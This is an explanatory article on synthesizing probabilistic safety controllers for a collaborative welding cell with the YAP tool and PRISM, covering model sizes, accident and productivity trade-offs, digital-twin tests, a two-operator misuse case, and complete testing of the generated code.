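| The model contains a loop that earns a score on every round | The total grows without limit and PRISM cannot optimise it | Find the loop with PRISM's facilities and remove it, or limit the period |
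| The cell gets stuck before the work is finished | The work piece is never completed, while freedom from accidents may look excellent | Check for early deadlocks and inspect the policy's graph |
| No controller satisfies evoChecker's constraints | evoChecker relaxes the constraints and returns a controller anyway | Check the result against the original limits and redefine the design space |

Gleirscher and Calinescu report that removing loops from a large model can require intricate revisions. PRISM also limited them to scoring actions when they optimised several quantities, although scoring states would have been a more natural way to represent how long someone is exposed to a danger.

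Early deadlocks are easy to miss because the safety query uses "weak until", so a cell stuck in a hazardous state passes if no accident occurs. For policies with fewer than 1,000 states, the researchers manually inspected the graphs to check that a path led from the start to the end of the cycle and that the paths out of hazardous states did not end in a deadlock.

The relaxed constraints are probably the easiest problem to overlook, because the engineer still gets a controller and has no reason to suspect it without checking the limits again.

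### Other methods for robots that work with people

SAFER-HRC, a method Askarpour and colleagues published in 2016, is more a way to check a design than to choose one. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, it describes each action by the conditions that must hold before, during and after it, and a solver looks for runs that violate a safety condition. A violation pauses the cell. Later work added a model of operator errors, so that designers can revise a controller until it handles them. SAFER-HRC treats severity in finer detail than YAP, but YAP can compare several responses to the same hazard and produces a policy that a program can execute.

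Timed games are a stronger alternative in one respect. The model checker UPPAAL-TIGA treats the environment as the controller's opponent and searches for a strategy that reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states whatever the environment does. Its models use continuous time, whereas YAP's advance in steps. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that games suit unpredictable surroundings better, and they planned to move to stochastic games. They cite more efficient algorithms as a reason to use MDPs, and argue that work with many different kinds of action often needs explicit rules for resumption, which risk factors provide.

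These differences matter most in modelling the operator. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that model the human as an adversary, as a collaborator or as an agent with uncertain behaviour. UPPAAL-TIGA models the operator as an adversary. YAP's 2020 productivity query in effect treated the operator as a collaborator, and the redesign modelled the operator as an agent with uncertain behaviour.

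Some of the same researchers used a different method for a robot that moves between machines on a shop floor. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) started from a diagram of the work process and added hazards and responses to it by hand. When a hazard arises on one of the robot's journeys, the controller can stop (delay 20, risk 0), slow down (delay 13, risk 2) or take a detour (delay 15, risk 1). It picks one at random, and the designer has to choose the probability of each. The researchers tried every combination of probabilities in steps of 0.2, or 21 settings per hazard, and kept those with the best trade-offs between risk and delay. This method is easier to understand than YAP's risk factors, but the search grows quickly with the number of hazards.

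Selecting controllers with a model checker has become more common since then. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of applications, describes a clear trend from verifying finished systems towards generating controllers from MDPs, often with several competing objectives. Other recent work covers only some of the steps YAP takes from hazard list to controller. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) uses PRISM to calculate how likely the robot is to injure someone. Adding a detection system of average quality reduced the probability of one hazard tenfold. The engineers compare such configurations themselves, and PRISM does not choose a controller. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) starts, as YAP does, from a hazard analysis, in this case of a robot that helps people dress. It uses a tool called FRET to turn the results into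 formal requirements, but developers still have to design a controller that meets them.

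## How the controllers performed in the model and in simulation

In their 2020 experiment, Gleirscher and Calinescu started with a model of the welding cell that contained only one hazard, HC, and added six more critical events one at a time. They wanted to find out how large the models would become, how long the tools would take and how likely an accident would be under the selected policies. For each of the seven models, PRISM selected a policy under each of three queries: maximum use, maximum productivity and optimal use.

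### Seven models of growing size

The last three columns of the table show the lowest freedom from accidents under each query, which is the value for the policy's most dangerous state.

| Critical events | States | YAP time | Longest PRISM time | Maximum use | Maximum productivity | Optimal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC | 322 | 40 ms | 0.15 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| + HS | 930 | 52 ms | 0.9 s | 7% | 0% | 95% |
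| + WS | 1,088 | 44 ms | 2.1 s | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| + HRW | 7,675 | 65 ms | 13.3 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| + HW | 21,281 | 76 ms | 46.6 s | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| + RT | 21,965 | 87 ms | 53.8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| + RC | 21,670 | 162 ms | 51.1 s | 0% | 0% | 100% |

PRISM's search took almost all the computing time, but still less than a minute on a laptop processor. Adding HRW multiplied the number of states by seven, and adding HW nearly tripled it again. Adding RT and RC changed the model's size little, because they are accidents for which the researchers defined no responses. RC even made the model slightly smaller, since it came with six more dependencies. Seven critical events are few for an industrial machine, and the experiment does not show how PRISM would perform with thirty.

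The optimal-use query did best because it scores only the controller's actions, so PRISM cannot improve the score by letting the robot or the operator move first. The other two queries also reward finishing the work, so the robot's and operator's actions can compete with the controller's.

PRISM also calculated the lowest freedom from accidents over all policies in each model, which was always between 90% and 93%. No policy should be able to fall below that minimum, so it is unclear how some reached 0%. The explanation for the difference between the queries is still plausible, but the exact figures may be wrong.

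Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high freedom from accidents, as in the 100% results, is limited evidence that the controller itself is effective. The largest model has 12,079 hazardous states, but its optimal-use policy contains only 36. The policy chooses the operator's actions and includes only the hazards those choices lead to, whereas a real operator could get into many others. One would have to separate the controller's contribution to the result from that of the operator's convenient behaviour.

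### Accidents and productivity in the 2021 model

The 2021 model produced a lower figure that deserves more trust, because the operator's decisions in it are random. Gleirscher and colleagues used three hazards, HS, HC and HRW, and compared the cell with and without a safety controller:

| Freedom from accidents | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety controller | 63% | 97% | 100% |
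| Without a safety controller | 63% | 87% | 100% |

The average probability of an accident fell from 13% to 3%, a reduction of 77%. These probabilities are calculated from a hazardous state, so they can't be converted into accidents per shift or per year.

The controller did not change the lowest value. In the most dangerous state, the chance of an accident is 37% with or without the controller. A likely reason is that the sensors have failed to detect the operator in that state, or that the accident can happen before the controller can act. A better controller would not help in either case, but a better sensor or a physical barrier might.

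To find out how much safety reduces productivity, the researchers returned to the MDP version of the model and fixed the responses by hand. They added up the productivity and risk scores over 50 steps and left warnings out of the comparison.

| Response to HRW | Response to HS | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Full stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Force limiting | Full stop | 44.75 | 9 |
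| Full stop | Force limiting | 46.26 | 49 |
| Full stop | Speed and separation monitoring | 48.15 | 59 |
| Force limiting | Force limiting | 49.90 | 58 |
| Force limiting | Speed and separation monitoring | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller is 39% more productive than one that always stops, and its risk score is 77% lower than without a controller. Gleirscher and colleagues describe it as "only 25% less productive" than the cell without a controller, and they repeated that figure in the version they submitted to *Science of Computer Programming*. But by their own numbers, the controller reduces productivity by about 20%, and the cell is 25% more productive without it.

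Most of the benefit comes from limiting the robot's force at the workbench (HRW) instead of stopping it, which raises productivity by 21% and the risk score only from 0 to 9. Also relaxing the response to an intruder in the cell (HS) adds at most another 15% but raises the risk score to 68. The researchers call this the most difficult trade-off in the table. A full stop for HRW with speed and separation monitoring for HS is a bad choice because it is both less productive and riskier than force limiting for both hazards.

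Both scores were the same whether the response to HC was a monitored stop, a full stop or hand-guided operation, presumably because the response to HS deals with an intruder before the person gets close to the welder.

The researchers originally asked whether their controllers would cause fewer hard stops than a basic controller that switches the cell off at every intrusion. They answered with these productivity scores instead of counting stops. The scores are also the highest the model allows, so a real shift would probably produce less.

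### From the policy to running code

A robot cannot execute a policy directly, so YAP translates the controller's part of it into a program in the language C#. For this, the engineer has to specify which sensor readings correspond to which states of the model, and which low-level commands carry out a change such as a switch to force limiting. The finished program runs in a loop:

1. It waits until one of the monitored values changes.
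2. It compares the new combination of readings and hazard phases with the combinations that need a response according to the model.
3. If it finds a match, it sends the command, for example to switch the safety mode or to turn on a warning light.
4. It updates the phases of the hazards. If a phase has changed, it checks again, and otherwise it goes back to waiting.

Gleirscher and colleagues ran this program in their digital twin of the cell. The robot, welder, operator and sensors each have a simulated counterpart, and these exchange messages over a network. A process controller assigns the normal tasks, and the safety controller can override it. Because the physical equipment has the same interfaces, the program could control the real cell without modification.

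The tests followed one scenario. The operator reaches across the workbench while the robot is working, steps back, enters the cell and walks up to the welder, which can trigger HRW, HS and HC in turn. The researchers varied how long the operator waited at four points: before reaching over the bench, at the bench, before entering the cell and at the welder. They drew the waiting times at random, with the whole walk taking less than 20 seconds, so that the operator met the robot and the welder at different moments of their work. Another program recorded all messages, and a checker tested each recording against the requirements:

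- The controller registers a hazard within 0.25 milliseconds of the sensor readings that indicate it.
- It mitigates every hazard it has registered.
- The hazard later returns to inactive, and work resumes as far as possible.
- No accident happens.

All 100 tests passed. Together they covered every phase of the three hazards and every kind of robot and welder activity that the operator could interrupt. The series took less than two hours. In a separate measurement of 1,000 runs of the control loop, the longest run took about 40 milliseconds, including the switch to another safety mode. A person walking briskly covers about six centimetres in that time.

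If the tests count as independent random samples, 100 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% in this scenario, at the 95% confidence level. The tests also don't show what happens when a sensor fails. The detection requirement starts from the sensor reading, so the controller can meet it even if the range finder misses the operator.

### The second operator

The researchers also tested the controller in a misuse case, a scenario meant to go beyond its design. One operator reached across the workbench while a second walked to the welder. The controller responded correctly to the first operator but did not register HS or HC for the second, who got no warning to leave and ended up close to the active welder.

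This happened because the researchers had assumed a single operator and so excluded this combination of hazards from the risk model. The generated program responds only to combinations in the model. The range finder could have detected the second person, but the program had no response for a person near the welder while someone else was at the bench.

This makes the failure more serious than a gap in the tests. A simple interlock that switched off the welder whenever anything came close would have protected the second operator. The generated controller is better at keeping work going in the situations its designers foresaw, but here it was less safe than the interlock. It would be more cautious if it stopped the cell whenever the sensors reported a combination that the model excludes.

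Gleirscher and colleagues say that covering several operators would require changes to the risk and process models, such as removing the dependency between HRW and HS. They say an extended risk assessment would normally find this case, but that it was not relevant to this process and they left it out to keep the example simple. By their definition, a controller is valid if it passes the use case and the nearest misuse case that defeats it requires implausible inputs. This controller's validity therefore depends on how implausible it is that a colleague walks into the cell. That doesn't seem very implausible in a factory unless a fence or a strict access rule prevents it.

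Model checking could not have found the problem, because the model did not include a second person. The guarantee puts an upper bound on the probability of an accident if one trained operator works in the cell and the other assumptions hold, but it gives no information about the risk if they don't.

### How much depends on guessed probabilities

Gleirscher and colleagues could not collect data from the laboratory replica, so the model's probabilities of human error and of accidents were best guesses. The probabilities that PRISM calculated from these guesses can't be more reliable than the guesses themselves.

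They reply that they built the model so that its results depend more on rankings, such as which of two safety modes is more dangerous, than on exact numbers. They therefore think the difference between the best controller in the model and the best one in the digital twin should not reduce confidence in the controller. The engineer could get better numbers by observing the cell, then update the model and run the search again.

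The reply works when one controller is stricter than another for every hazard. A full stop for both HRW and HS has a lower risk score than force limiting for both, whatever positive values the engineer assigns to the risky actions. The reply works less well when a controller is stricter for one hazard and more lenient for another. In the productivity table, force limiting for both hazards has a risk score of 58, while a full stop for HRW combined with speed and separation monitoring for HS has a score of 59. Force limiting at the workbench contributes 9 of the 58 points. If the engineer had scored it at 11, the order would be reversed.

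The reply doesn't apply to the 97%, the 3% or the 77% reduction in accidents. These figures come directly from the assumed probabilities, so a company could not use them to show that its cell meets a required accident rate. Repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values would show which conclusions hold throughout. The researchers planned to do part of this, using adjustable parameters for sensor failure and human error.

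### Proving that the code matches the model

Even with a perfect model, the translation into code could introduce mistakes, and 100 tests of one scenario might miss them. Gleirscher and Peleska consider the code generator hard, if not infeasible, to verify formally. They proposed testing each generated controller so thoroughly that passing amounts to a proof. *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors* (Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska, 2022) expanded this into a full development process, again with the welding cell as the example.

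YAP generates the controller program, this time in C++, and a test reference from the selected policy. The test reference is a state machine that specifies which inputs lead to which outputs for each combination of hazard phases. A separate library, libfsmtest, derives the tests from the reference and runs them on the program.

A test suite is complete if every program that behaves like the reference passes it and every program that behaves differently fails at least one test. A finite number of tests can achieve this only with some knowledge about the program. Without a limit on its internal states, for example, the program could behave correctly a thousand times and then do something else. The method rests on these conditions:

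- The program has no more internal states than the reference.
- It uses the same conditions as the reference to decide between responses.
- These conditions never overlap, so every input leads to exactly one response.

If they hold, all inputs that meet the same condition have the same effect in a given state, and testing one of them is enough. The limit on the number of states determines how long the test sequences have to be. YAP generates code with a simple, flat structure so that standard text-processing tools such as `grep` and `sort` can check the first two conditions.

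Errors in the test software could hide a fault in the controller. Gleirscher and Peleska therefore create altered copies of the controller program and check that the test suite rejects every copy whose behaviour has changed. In the 2022 process, separate programs also check the generated tests and the log of the test run. Safety standards would require evidence that these checkers work, but the checkers are much simpler than the test generator. Gleirscher and colleagues based this part on DO-178C, the aviation software standard, because it has the strictest rules for such tools.

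Complete testing is a much stronger check of the code than the 100 runs in the digital twin, and it doesn't need a realistic simulator. But it only shows that the code matches the reference. A controller that doesn't account for the second operator would pass every test, because the reference leaves that person out too. The 2022 argument also relies on the assumptions that the hazard list is complete and the model of the cell is trustworthy. It doesn't settle how to qualify the model checker, which the researchers describe as ongoing research.

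### Physical tests and later uses

The researchers intended to test the controller on the physical cell next, but no such test appears to have been published. In 2022, Stefanakos and colleagues worked with a mobile robot in a prototype manufacturing cell, but they built their controller with a different method, so their study provides no evidence about YAP.

There also appear to be no published applications of YAP from 2023 to 2026, by Gleirscher or anyone else. The latest known application is the 2022 work on complete testing.
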